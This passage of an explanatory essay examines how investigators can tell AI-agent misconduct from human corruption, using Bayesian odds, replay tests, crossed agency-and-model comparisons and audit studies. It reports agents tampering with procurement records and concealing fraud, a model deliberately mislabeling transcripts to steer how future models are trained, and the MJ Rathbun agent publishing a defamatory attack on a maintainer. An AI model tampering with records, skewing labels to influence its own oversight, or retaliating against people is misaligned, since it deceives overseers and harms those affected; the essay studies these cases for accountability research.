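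A real investigator would see only one of these runs. If that run was the cover-up, the agent would look like an obedient tool, and the investigator would have no reason to suspect that it sometimes acts against its users. If that run was the leak, Marcus could describe the agent as defective, and he would be partly right. The run in which the agent first sent the false figure and then exposed it contains both kinds of misconduct.

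Obedience is also a matter of degree. Marcus never told GPT-5.5 to hide a fraud. He gave it an innocent-sounding reason for changing a file, and it never wrote that it was concealing anything. It might have missed the fraud, or seen it and carried on. The other runs show that the model could recognise the problem, but not that it did so in this one. The remedy depends on which happened, because a model that misses fraud needs to get better at spotting it, while one that sees fraud and helps anyway needs stronger limits.

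Over 20 runs each, DeepSeek V4 tampered with records every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. These rates are imprecise because the samples are small. Even a model that tampered in 16% of runs could plausibly show none in 20. The researchers also searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing particular models, so they warn against using the figures as a ranking. Still, Marcus's requests can't fully explain the tampering, because some models almost never went along with them.

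A further experiment by Lynch and colleagues is close to an ideal replay test. They asked models to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused in every transcript, so "non-compliant" was always correct. When the prompt said that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of attempts. When the researchers reversed that sentence, so that the other label would be penalised instead, the error rate fell to 3.3%. Since nothing else changed, the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors.

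The result also suggests a risk in running replays. An auditor with hundreds of runs to sort will probably ask a model to label them, and that model might skew its labels to influence what happens to the agent under investigation. It would be safer not to tell the model what the labels are for, and to have a person check a sample.

### Who acted is usually clearer than why

Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 documented incidents and studies from 2026, grouped into 16 rows. For each row, they gave separate ratings for their confidence that an autonomous agent had carried out the act and their confidence in the stated reason.

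| Confidence | Rows for who acted | Rows for why |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 1 |
| Between high and medium | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 7 |
| Low | 1 | 8 |

The reason for an action gets a high rating only where there was a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. Only one row meets that standard, and it covers economic experiments in which pricing agents arrived at high prices without any agreement. Anthropic's four incidents have a high rating for who acted and a medium one for why, marked as "revised" because the explanation changed while the identity of the actor did not. The intrusion into Hugging Face has the same ratings, since investigators agree that OpenAI's agents did it but disagree about what the agents were after.

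The gap is probably real, but establishing who acted would be harder in a ministry than the table suggests. Most of the incidents come from training, testing or research, where the developer or evaluator had the logs and chose to publish. Lemieux and Abouzeid also left out incidents in which a person directed the misuse, which removes many of the cases that an investigator of a corrupt office would find hardest to tell apart from misalignment.

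Lemieux and Abouzeid class only one incident as a real deployment. In it, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator was anonymous at first, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the attack the operator had directed. Lemieux and Abouzeid had low confidence about both who acted and why.

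## Weighing the evidence where misconduct is common

An investigator who can't be certain who acted, or why, can still judge how likely each explanation is, using the evidence in the case and how often each cause occurs. The same four laptop orders can justify strong suspicion of the agent where officials rarely cheat, but very little suspicion where they often do.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the two. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

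The investigator starts with the prior odds, meaning the odds before any evidence about the case. These usually come from a base rate, which is how often something happens in general, such as the share of purchasing offices with a corrupt official. The investigator then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

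> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

To turn odds of 3 to 1 back into a probability, divide 3 by 4, which gives 75%.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it seems. The deputy head's accusation against the agent had a ratio of only about 1.1, so it barely changed the odds.

### The same orders in two countries

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of purchasing agents are faulty, meaning that they split contracts without anyone telling them to, whether through misalignment or error. Suppose also that faulty agents and corrupt officials always split contracts, that nothing else causes splits, and that agents are equally likely to be faulty in honest and corrupt offices.

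Now take 1,000 purchasing offices in a country where 2% of offices have corrupt officials, and another 1,000 in a country where half do.

| | 2% of offices corrupt | 50% of offices corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Offices with a faulty agent | 50 | 50 |
| Offices with corrupt officials | 20 | 500 |
| Offices with both | 1 | 25 |
| Offices with split contracts | 69 | 525 |
| Share of those with a faulty agent | 50 of 69, or 72% | 50 of 525, or 9.5% |

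The odds form gives the same answers. A faulty agent always produces splits, while an office with a sound agent has them only if its officials are corrupt. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 in the cleaner country and 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 in the more corrupt one. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by these ratios gives 50 to 19 and 2 to 19.

The agents are equally good in both countries. Suspicion of them is lower in the second only because corruption already accounts for most of the splits. This is an example of explaining away, in which one cause of an event becomes less probable when another becomes likely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized the idea with the example of a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Someone who hears the alarm and then learns of an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar.

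Suppose investigators now prove that the deputy head ordered the splits. They have a confession and, because people sometimes confess falsely, have confirmed it with messages and bank transfers. The splits would have appeared whether or not the agent was faulty, so they are no longer evidence about the agent. The probability that it is faulty returns to 5% in both countries.

The probability that the agent is faulty doesn't fall to zero, because 25 of the 500 corrupt offices in the second country also have a faulty agent. This is easy to miss in the cleaner country, where a drop from 72% to 5% can seem to clear the agent. The confession removes a reason to suspect the agent, but it gives no reason to trust it more than any other agent. Greater trust would require evidence about the agent itself, such as a record of running slow but lawful tenders when nobody was watching.

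### Adding a replay test

Suppose the auditor then replays the orders without the deputy head's message, and the agent fails the test if it still splits most of them. A faulty agent fails 80% of the time and a sound one 8% of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 10.

| What the auditor already knows | Before the test | If the agent fails | If the agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits, where 2% of offices are corrupt | 72% | 96% | 36% |
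| Splits, where 50% of offices are corrupt | 9.5% | 51% | 2% |
| Splits that an official has provably ordered | 5% | 34% | 1% |

The same failed test leaves little doubt that the agent is faulty in the cleaner country, but in the more corrupt one the odds are about even. To be 95% sure that the agent was faulty, an auditor would need further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 7 in the first country and 180 in the second. If an official's guilt were already proved, the ratio would have to be about 360.

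Auditors in corrupt institutions therefore need evidence that a faulty agent would often produce and a sound one almost never would. More evidence of the ordinary kind, such as another dozen split contracts, won't help much, because a corrupt office with a sound agent would produce it too.

Investigators are most likely to neglect the bottom row of the table. There the official is guilty, but there is still about a one-in-three chance that the agent would split contracts for an honest successor. An investigator who closes the file after the confession never runs the test that would reveal this. Whether that chance justifies withdrawing the agent depends on how much harm would come from withdrawing a sound agent and how much from keeping a misaligned one.

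### How the assumptions change the answer

Corruption and agent faults may well be linked. An agent in a corrupt office can learn bad practices from the office's files, and officials who dislike tenders may give it targets that no tender can meet. Suppose 20% of agents are faulty in corrupt offices and 5% elsewhere. In the country where half the offices are corrupt, the probability that the agent is faulty is then about 24% after split contracts are found, and proof of an official's guilt lowers it only to 20%. A failed replay after that would raise it to 71%. Corruption could also make agent faults less likely, if corrupt officials preferred agents that acted only on orders.

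A replay may be less reliable in a corrupt office. The auditor removes the deputy head's message but may not know about another instruction, hidden in a supplier file, that even a sound agent would follow. If sound agents failed the test 40% of the time for this reason, the likelihood ratio would drop from 10 to 2, and the 34% in the table would fall to 9.5%.

What the official has confessed to also matters. The example assumes that corrupt officials split every contract they can, but a real official might take bribes on road building and buy laptops honestly. If corrupt officials split this kind of purchase 40% of the time and faulty agents split it 50% of the time, proof that the deputy head is corrupt in general leaves about an 8% chance that the agent is faulty. Only proof that the deputy head caused these particular splits brings that chance back to 5%.

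The prior for the agent is the weakest input. Nobody knows what share of purchasing agents split contracts unprompted, and results from other tasks are a poor substitute. The agents in the AI Security Institute's tests, for example, were attacking computer networks, and even on that task the rate of unsanctioned actions varied widely between models. The table below repeats the calculation for the more corrupt country with three different priors.

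| Assumed share of faulty agents | After the splits | After a failed replay as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 83% |

An auditor who reports only "51%" therefore hides most of the uncertainty. A range such as "17% to 83%, depending on how common such faults are" looks less professional but is more honest. The base rate of corruption is also uncertain, especially in an opaque institution, because conviction figures cover only the officials who were caught.

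Several weak signs can also look like strong evidence when they share a hidden source. Suppose the ministry's internal report, the vendor's statement and a newspaper article all blame the agent, and each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 27, and the probability of a faulty agent in the more corrupt country would rise from 9.5% to 74%. But if all three rely on a log extract that the deputy head supplied, the combined ratio is still about 3, and the probability rises only to 24%. The auditor should trace each sign to its source before multiplying the ratios.

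The person who picks the prior may benefit from the choice. The vendor could say that 90% of such offices are corrupt and only 1% of its agents are faulty, which makes a faulty agent about 1% likely after the splits. The deputy head could say that 2% of offices are corrupt and 20% of agents are faulty, which makes a faulty agent 93% likely. Neither has lied about the orders or miscalculated. It would be better for somebody without a stake to set a range of priors before seeing the evidence, and for the auditor to report the likelihood ratios separately so that readers can try their own priors.

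Records of past investigations may not give a fair prior. Of the 525 offices with split contracts in the more corrupt country, 500 are corrupt, and 5% of those have a faulty agent. The other 25 are honest, and all of them have a faulty agent. Someone who studied only these offices would conclude that agents behave much better around corrupt officials, although the example assumes that officials don't affect how agents behave.

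### MJ Rathbun's attack on a maintainer

In one real case, the target of an agent's attack published odds for the competing explanations. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting tool that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, turned it down because the project requires a human who understands the change to take part in each contribution, and the account appeared to be an AI agent. He describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

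The account responded with a 1,100-word blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity. The account had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, and it presented some invented details as fact. It later apologised and kept offering code to other projects.

Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noted a run of crustacean emoji on the account's profile, which pointed to OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents on Moltbook. An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file called SOUL.md. Both the operator and the agent can edit this file, so an investigator with a complete copy still can't tell from it who wrote a given line.

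Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a social experiment. The agent's job was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it often, and the operator usually answered its questions with replies as short as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

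The operator also published the personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file included instructions not to stand down when it was right and, in cruder words, not to be unpleasant, but nothing about attacking anyone.

Shambaugh then gave his odds.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | Activity day and night, posts too fast for a person to write, a combative personality file, an apology and no further attacks |
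| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose story nobody can check, who could message the agent throughout and waited six days to come forward |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No known attack of this kind before, and a study suggesting that people often posed as bots on Moltbook |

Within the 75%, Shambaugh considers two ways the file could have become combative. The operator may have written it that way, since some lines contain spelling mistakes and sound human. Or the agent may have gradually made it combative by editing itself, perhaps after reading Moltbook, since other lines sound like AI and the operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" appeared. He thinks it was probably some of both.

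### What the evidence can separate

Much of this evidence can show that an agent, rather than a person, did the work, but not whether the agent acted alone or followed an order. The activity record is the clearest example. Shambaugh used public data from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, to show that the account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours and that the attack came eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept that up by hand. But the public record would look the same if an operator had sent the agent a single message in the eighth hour.

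The speed and style of the posts have the same limitation. The agent's posts had many features typical of AI writing, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. That suggests different writers, but an agent's prose would read like AI whether or not somebody had told it to write the posts. The style isn't good evidence against a person posing as an agent either, because that person could have got the text from a chatbot, a possibility Shambaugh includes in that 5%.

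The apology is more useful evidence, because someone using the agent to provoke people would probably have kept going, but the agent did not attack anyone else. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising the blog closely. These signs only moderately favour an agent acting alone, because a troll might also have stopped after getting more attention than expected.

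Several other pieces of evidence depend on the operator's honesty. The operator denies ordering the attack, the operator's copy of the personality file explains the attack without such an order, and a blog post from the agent's account contains a matching copy with the last few lines missing. But the operator could publish on that blog, so the two copies aren't independent. An operator who had ordered the attack would have had a strong motive to supply all three.

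The agent's own testimony isn't much better evidence. It wrote on GitHub that its operator didn't tell it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack, and Shambaugh later counted this as evidence that it had acted alone. But he had earlier warned readers not to rely on that comment, because the agent also seemed to say there that it had deployed itself.

On the other side, someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, which would give an operator a financial motive to order the attack. Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no connection to the agent probably created it. That seems right, since strangers could do so just as easily whether or not anyone had ordered the attack.

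If we leave aside the 5%, Shambaugh's odds that the agent acted alone are 75 to 20, or 3.75 to 1. If he had started from even odds, his evidence would have a combined likelihood ratio of 3.75. A reader who accepted that ratio but initially thought an unprompted attack was only 10% likely would end up at about 29%. The two could therefore agree on how strong each piece of evidence is and still disagree about whether the agent probably acted alone.

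### The readers who suspected a person

Many readers did start from a much lower prior that the AI had acted on its own. A commenter called ag, replying to an earlier post by Shambaugh, thought it far more likely that a human wanted to punish someone for rejecting the program than that an AI had changed its own instructions and lashed out. That prior was reasonable in February 2026, when angry programmers were common and nobody had documented an agent doing this.

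Other cases could shift that prior in either direction. A commenter who runs a small trading agent told Shambaugh about waking up to find that the agent had published a Valentine's Day post about its relationship with its portfolio, with no human involvement. If the commenter is right, agents do sometimes post unprompted, but that post was harmless.

A more similar case points the other way. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent called Tom that wrote several blog posts complaining about its ban. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the I'm Being Censored Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that Tom's operator later said he "might have suggested" it write about the experience. This should make investigators somewhat more suspicious of other operators who claim they weren't involved. But one case can't show how often operators are involved, and suggesting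 a blog post is different from ordering an attack.

The nearest thing to a base rate in Shambaugh's list is a figure of about 54% for people posing as bots on Moltbook, which comes from Li's study of posting times. It can't be used as a base rate, because irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was posting, and an owner who sometimes steps in is not posing as a bot.

Some readers relied on the text instead. A commenter called Évelyne told Shambaugh that the attack departed too sharply from the agent's usual tone, and suspected that a person role-playing through the agent had taken the rejection personally. If Évelyne described the change of tone correctly, it is evidence of human involvement, because a new instruction could cause it. But the operator said that the agent switched between several models, which could change its tone without any new instruction.

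Another reader, Velveteen, gave ChatGPT a mildly worded prompt and got a similar rant about prejudice against AI. This countered Shambaugh's earlier claim that ordinary chatbots would refuse to write such a thing, and showed that an operator could have obtained the attack without asking for anything obviously nasty. But the result is weaker evidence of a human order than Velveteen may have thought, because if a mild prompt is enough, a personality file that praises free speech and pushing back might be too. Another commenter pointed out that the test also didn't include the search for damaging material about a particular person.

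In a Hacker News thread that begins with a comment by wtallis, another user was "100%" sure that a person had told the bot to complain, because somebody had pasted the dispute into a new conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the agent to be in the wrong. Someone pointed out in reply that one process can easily disagree with what another has produced. The test measured whether a model could recognise bad behaviour when asked to judge it, not what an agent with this personality file would do after a rejection. Mythos 5 showed a similar gap between judgement and behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

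Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* offers better evidence of human direction. Before the attack, the agent's blog had published what looked like a blank template, with gaps for a topic and a surprising insight. Gizmodo infers that somebody had directed the agent to produce hyperbolic posts. The template makes it very likely that a human contributed to the blogging. But the operator admits telling the agent to blog frequently, so the template is little help in determining whether anyone ordered the attack.

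After Schneier (2026) relayed the story in *Malicious AI*, a reader named Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt. Feenberg is right, and a 75% estimate is consistent with that uncertainty. But without the prompt, readers also can't be certain that a person gave the order.

### An operator's fault and an agent's fault

Shambaugh's first explanation already includes some human responsibility, although the probabilities of his three explanations add up to 100%, as if only one could be true. An operator who writes a combative file, tells the agent to answer critics on its own and doesn't check what it publishes has been careless at best. This carelessness doesn't clear the agent, just as the deputy head's confession doesn't clear the purchasing agent. If nobody ordered the attack, the agent chose personal abuse as a way to get its code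 accepted, despite the one line in its file that told it to behave decently.

The 75% is therefore not quite a probability of misalignment. If the operator wrote most of the file, the attack is partly a foreseeable result of human instructions. If the agent rewrote the file until it became aggressive, the case for misalignment is much stronger. Even if the operator ordered the attack, the model's compliance would show a weakness in its safeguards.

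Shambaugh argues that whether someone ordered the harassment or the agent drifted into it matters less than many people think, because easy, untraceable harassment is bad either way. That may be true for the next victim. The cause matters more to a developer, who would respond to a malicious order by training the model to refuse, and to drift by limiting what an agent can change about itself.

Better records could separate these explanations. Shambaugh asked for the history of the personality file, which would show when each line appeared and perhaps who wrote it. The operator's messages from the hours before the attack would be even more useful, if someone other than the operator had a copy. But the operator had spread the agent's work over models from several companies so that no single company could see all of it. A replay would also be hard, because the investigator would have to know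 which of those models was running when Shambaugh rejected the code.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use the case to illustrate their claim that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They checked OpenClaw for 20 warning conditions and found 17. They observe that the agent was the only actor anyone could identify in the Rathbun case. They accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. One such change would be a rule that tied each agent's account to a verified operator. Shambaugh would then have known whom to ask, though he would still have needed the messages to judge the reply.

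## Comparing agencies and models to separate their effects

A single case, such as MJ Rathbun's, often contains too little evidence to separate an agent's fault from the fault of the people around it. If several agencies use the same few models, investigators can compare many cases. A fault probably comes from the model if it appears at many agencies but only with that model, and from the agency if it appears at only that agency, whatever model is used there.

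Suppose a clean ministry and a corrupt one both use models Y and X for routine buying. An outside auditor reads a large sample of purchase files and counts how many contain a split contract. The results are hypothetical.

| | Model Y | Model X | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ministry | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Corrupt ministry | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Difference between ministries | 18 points | 18 points | |

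Changing from Y to X adds two percentage points in either ministry, so X seems to have a fault that Y lacks. Moving from the clean ministry to the corrupt one adds 18 points with either model, so the corrupt ministry has a much larger problem that changing the model won't fix. An auditor who saw only the 22% would probably blame the officials for all of it, which would be mostly correct. X's fault is easier to see in the clean ministry, where it doubles the rate.

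Real results may be less tidy.

| Where the splits appear | Probable source | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| With model X in every agency | The model | The vendor supplies X with the same bad instructions everywhere |
| In one agency with every model | The agency | Its old files or delivery targets, without any order from an official |
| Only with model X in one agency | Both together, such as a corrupt order and a model that obeys it | Somebody altered that agency's copy of X |
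| With every model in every agency | Something they share, such as the ordering software | A habit that many models acquired in training |

Even when the agency is the source, bribery may not be the motive. Castellani, Decarolis and Rovigatti studied Italian public contracts awarded from 2015 to 2017 and found that administrations split purchases into smaller lots to stay below the thresholds above which they had to buy through a central body. The administrations apparently wanted to keep control of their purchasing.

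### Officials who work for several organisations

Economists have made the same kind of comparison with people. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, used data on 16 million public purchases in Russia, where many procurement officers work with several organisations and many organisations work with several officers, so they could see how prices changed when an organisation switched officers. Prices fell sharply when the new officer was more effective and rose when the new officer was less effective. Officers and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices paid for similar goods, split about equally between them.

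The method works only if buyers are doing the same task and officers don't choose organisations because they work unusually well with them. To compare similar tasks, Best and colleagues used the text of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow groups, and they got similar results for medicines alone. The second condition still holds if good officers generally go to good organisations. But if an officer gets low prices only at one hospital and works there for that reason, the low prices come from the combination of officer and hospital rather than from either alone.

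The study measured how cheaply buyers purchase, not whether they do so honestly. Its indicators of corruption were weak predictors of which buyers paid high prices. An auditor who compared AI models on price alone could therefore miss a model that splits contracts but gets low prices.

Models are easier to compare than officials in one way, because the same model can work in a hundred agencies at once and purchases can be assigned to models at random. But there are far fewer models than officials, and results from a handful of models are weak evidence about models in general.

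### How many files the auditor needs

Even if X and Y were equally good, chance would make their results differ a little. The auditor therefore has to decide how much risk of error to accept. The usual choices are a significance level of 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The number of files needed for each model is then approximately:

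> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' misconduct rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance.

| | Clean ministry | Corrupt ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Rates for Y and X | 2% and 4% | 20% and 22% |
| Part in square brackets | 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058 | 0.16 + 0.1716 = 0.3316 |
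| Difference squared | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Files needed for each model | About 1,140 | About 6,500 |

The difference between the models is two percentage points in both ministries, but the auditor needs almost six times as many files to detect it in the corrupt one. In 1,000 files, two percentage points is 20 extra splits. When the rate is 2%, the number of splits typically varies by about 4 through chance alone, so 20 more would stand out. When the rate is 20%, it typically varies by about 13, so 20 more could easily be due to chance.

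If each ministry made 1,000 purchases a year and divided them equally between the models, the auditor would have enough files from the clean ministry in a little over two years. Collecting enough from the corrupt ministry would take 13 years, and both models would be long obsolete by then. An auditor who stopped at 1,140 files per model in the corrupt ministry would have only about a 22% chance of detecting X's fault. The auditor could then accurately report finding no significant difference between the models, but this would provide almost no reassurance that X was sound.

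The auditor needs only about 50 files from each ministry to detect the 18-point difference between them, and so could show within weeks that the corrupt ministry has a problem. Detecting that one of its models also has a problem would take much longer.

The figure of 6,500 is also optimistic. X will split some purchases that officials would have split anyway, which adds nothing to the count. If X's fault occurs independently of what the officials do, X's rate in the corrupt ministry would be about 21.6% instead of 22%, and the auditor would need about 9,700 files per model. The formula also treats every file as separate evidence. If one official's decision affects 50 purchases, those 50 files may provide little more evidence than a single file.

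The auditor can detect a model's faults more easily where there is less human misconduct. Checking clean agencies can reveal a fault in a model that corrupt agencies also use. Within the corrupt ministry, the auditor could count only splits that benefited no firm with links to an official. If those occurred in 1% of Y's files and 3% of X's, about 760 files per model would be enough to detect the difference. The auditor would have to decide which firms count as linked before seeing which model handled each purchase, because they might otherwise be tempted to choose a definition that produced a result.

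### Six models in three simulated governments

Researchers can run simulations without waiting for real purchases. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) tested six models in three invented systems of government. Each agent played an institution, such as a treasury or parliament, with its own goals and powers. A separate program passed messages between the agents and determined the results of their actions.

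The "communist" system had 21 agents and concentrated power in the executive. The "socialist" system had 23, including an elected parliament and a constitutional court. The "federal" system had 28, with separate branches of government and an audit office. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru stress that these are stylised templates, not descriptions of real countries.

An AI judge then checked segments of each transcript for misconduct. The table gives the share of runs with at least one sufficiently serious instance of "core corruption", the researchers' term for acts such as bribery, fraud or favouritism.

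| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model, except for models whose rates were already at or near 100%. The results for GPT-5 mini and Claude fit this conclusion. Averaged over those two models, the rate ranges from 15% in the socialist system to 51% in the federal one, a difference of 36 points. Averaged over the three systems, the two models differ by 26 points.

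Across all six models the result is the opposite, with averages varying more between models (23% to 100%) than between the three systems (57% to 74%). Leaving out the models near 100% favours structure, because structure could make little visible difference to their results. A reasonable reading is that structure can matter a great deal for a model that sometimes behaves well, but that a bad enough model misbehaves under any of the three systems.

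Crossed comparisons also cannot detect a further increase once the failure rate reaches 100%. Qwen3.5 4B failed in every run, so a worse structure could not have raised its rate. Likewise, if officials in a real ministry split every large contract, the rate would be 100% whether the model was faulty or sound, and examining more files could not show which it was.

The paper attributes the 100% rates to models being capable enough to overwhelm weak constraints, but its own results don't fit this explanation well. The 4B model is small, with about four billion parameters, and the larger 9B version did better in the socialist system. GPT-5 mini and Claude, which are surely more capable than either, had much lower rates.

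GPT-5 mini did worst in the communist system and Claude did worst in the federal one. If that pattern is real, neither system is safer for every model, and an agency would have to test the model it planned to use. But most cells contain only ten runs, and none has more than 12. Claude's 10% is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 44.5%, and its 60% with one from 26% to 88%. Under the formula above, distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 60% takes about 40 runs per cell.

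The AI judge is another source of error. When people checked its work on 200 segments, they agreed with 82% of its corruption flags, and it had flagged 74% of the segments in which they saw corruption. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that the rates they report are slightly too low, since the judge missed more segments than it wrongly flagged.

That may be right for segments but not for whole runs. A run counts as corrupt if a single segment qualifies, and runs averaged roughly 150 segments. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of innocent segments, a run of that length with no corruption would have nearly an 80% chance of being counted as corrupt. The judge can't have been that unreliable everywhere, because nine of Claude's ten runs in the socialist system passed even the broadest test. Still, longer transcripts give the judge more chances to make a mistake, and the paper acknowledges that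 differences in length may have affected the rates.

No human officials took part in these simulations, so the differences between systems come from how the agents behaved. Some of the 18-point gap between the two ministries could therefore be agent misconduct that the corrupt ministry's rules and targets bring out regardless of which model it uses.

### Measurements that suspects can't edit

The comparison of the two ministries assumed that the auditor could recognise every split contract, but the corrupt ministry keeps the files. If its officials hid half the splits, the recorded rates for Y and X would be 10% and 11%, and the auditor would need about 14,700 files per model. If they hid more of the splits made with one model than with the other, the comparison could make the worse model look better, no matter how many files the auditor read.

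Researchers who study human corruption have dealt with this problem for decades. In one of the best-known experiments, Olken (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. He randomly chose some villages and told them that government auditors would certainly inspect the project. In the others, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%.

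After the villages finished building, Olken's own engineers dug ten square holes, 40 centimetres wide, at random places in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Other members of the team asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had actually cost, then compared the estimate with what the village said it had spent. Officials could not hide missing gravel from the engineers with a false receipt, because they would have had to buy the gravel and add it to the road.

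Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so Olken also built four short test roads with carefully measured quantities and had engineers dig them up to learn how much would appear to be missing from an honest project. The ministry's auditor could similarly include purchases known to be lawful, to measure how often the method falsely detects a split.

In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. If audits had no effect, the probability of a difference at least that large would be about 5.8%, just above the usual 5% limit. When Olken included smaller works built alongside the roads, such as drains and retaining walls, the difference rose to 9.1 percentage points and that probability fell to 3.4%.

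The government auditors' reports would have been a poor substitute for the holes. The auditors found some problem in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural violations, such as missing receipts or improper tendering, which can result from carelessness as well as dishonesty. The audits also led to project officials' relatives getting more of the jobs. An auditor who counts only split contracts could likewise report an improvement when officials have merely switched to another kind of misconduct.

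Olken also tried bringing more people in the same villages to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but the average effect was small. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a later paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, found a large effect in villages without an audit and none where an audit was under way. The effects of two influences on misconduct therefore don't always simply add together, although those of the agency and the model do in the invented table. If X were four points worse than Y in the corrupt ministry but only two points worse in the clean one, the auditor would need about 7,800 files in each of the four cells to establish that the gaps differed.

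Olken's holes can reveal missing gravel, but not whether an office that overpays is corrupt or just inefficient. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, estimated this from how Italian public bodies responded to a new choice. They call waste active if the decision-maker benefits, for example through a bribe, and passive if nobody in the office gains, as with red tape.

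In 2000 Italy set up a central purchasing agency, Consip, from which public bodies could buy ordinary goods at prices it had already negotiated. An official who overpays out of incompetence loses nothing by switching to Consip, but one who overpays in return for bribes would lose the bribes. So if the bodies that pay most are also the most likely to switch, their high prices are probably passive waste, which comes from incompetence rather than corruption. According to the EOPP blog (2008), central government paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods, and passive waste made up 83% of total estimated waste.

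The data were less independent than Olken's. Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, explain that the data came from a survey covering 6,068 purchases by 208 public bodies, which were expected to answer from their own records. A corrupt office could have left out its worst purchases. Lotti and colleagues also found that Consip's arrival lowered prices by 22% for bodies that kept buying on their own, probably because they could now see what a good price was. The bodies that Bandiera and colleagues had used as a benchmark were therefore benefiting from Consip too. Correcting for that raised the estimated saving from buying through Consip from 28% to 37%, and then accounting for brands lowered it to 20%.

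The logic would still be useful in the ministry. Suppose the government offers every office a central laptop contract that is lawful and as fast as splitting. An agent that splits orders only to meet its delivery target should start using the contract. An official steering money to a friend's firm has a reason to avoid it and to tell the agent to do the same. But an agent that copies old files might also ignore the contract, so continued splitting wouldn't prove that an official was behind it.

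The person who checks the files may also have interests. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing rules, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, often for less than the required measurements would cost.

The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements. Among plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the engineers found 19% there.

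The ministry's four orders of €48,000 are similarly just below a limit. Such a cluster might be innocent if, for example, a plant cleans up just enough to comply. In Gujarat, repeat measurements ruled that out because they didn't cluster just below the limit.

Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' incentives for about half the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had engineers recheck a fifth of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less.

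Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the same firm can be compared under the old and new rules. Under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, and the experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most because the researchers introduced nearly all of it together.

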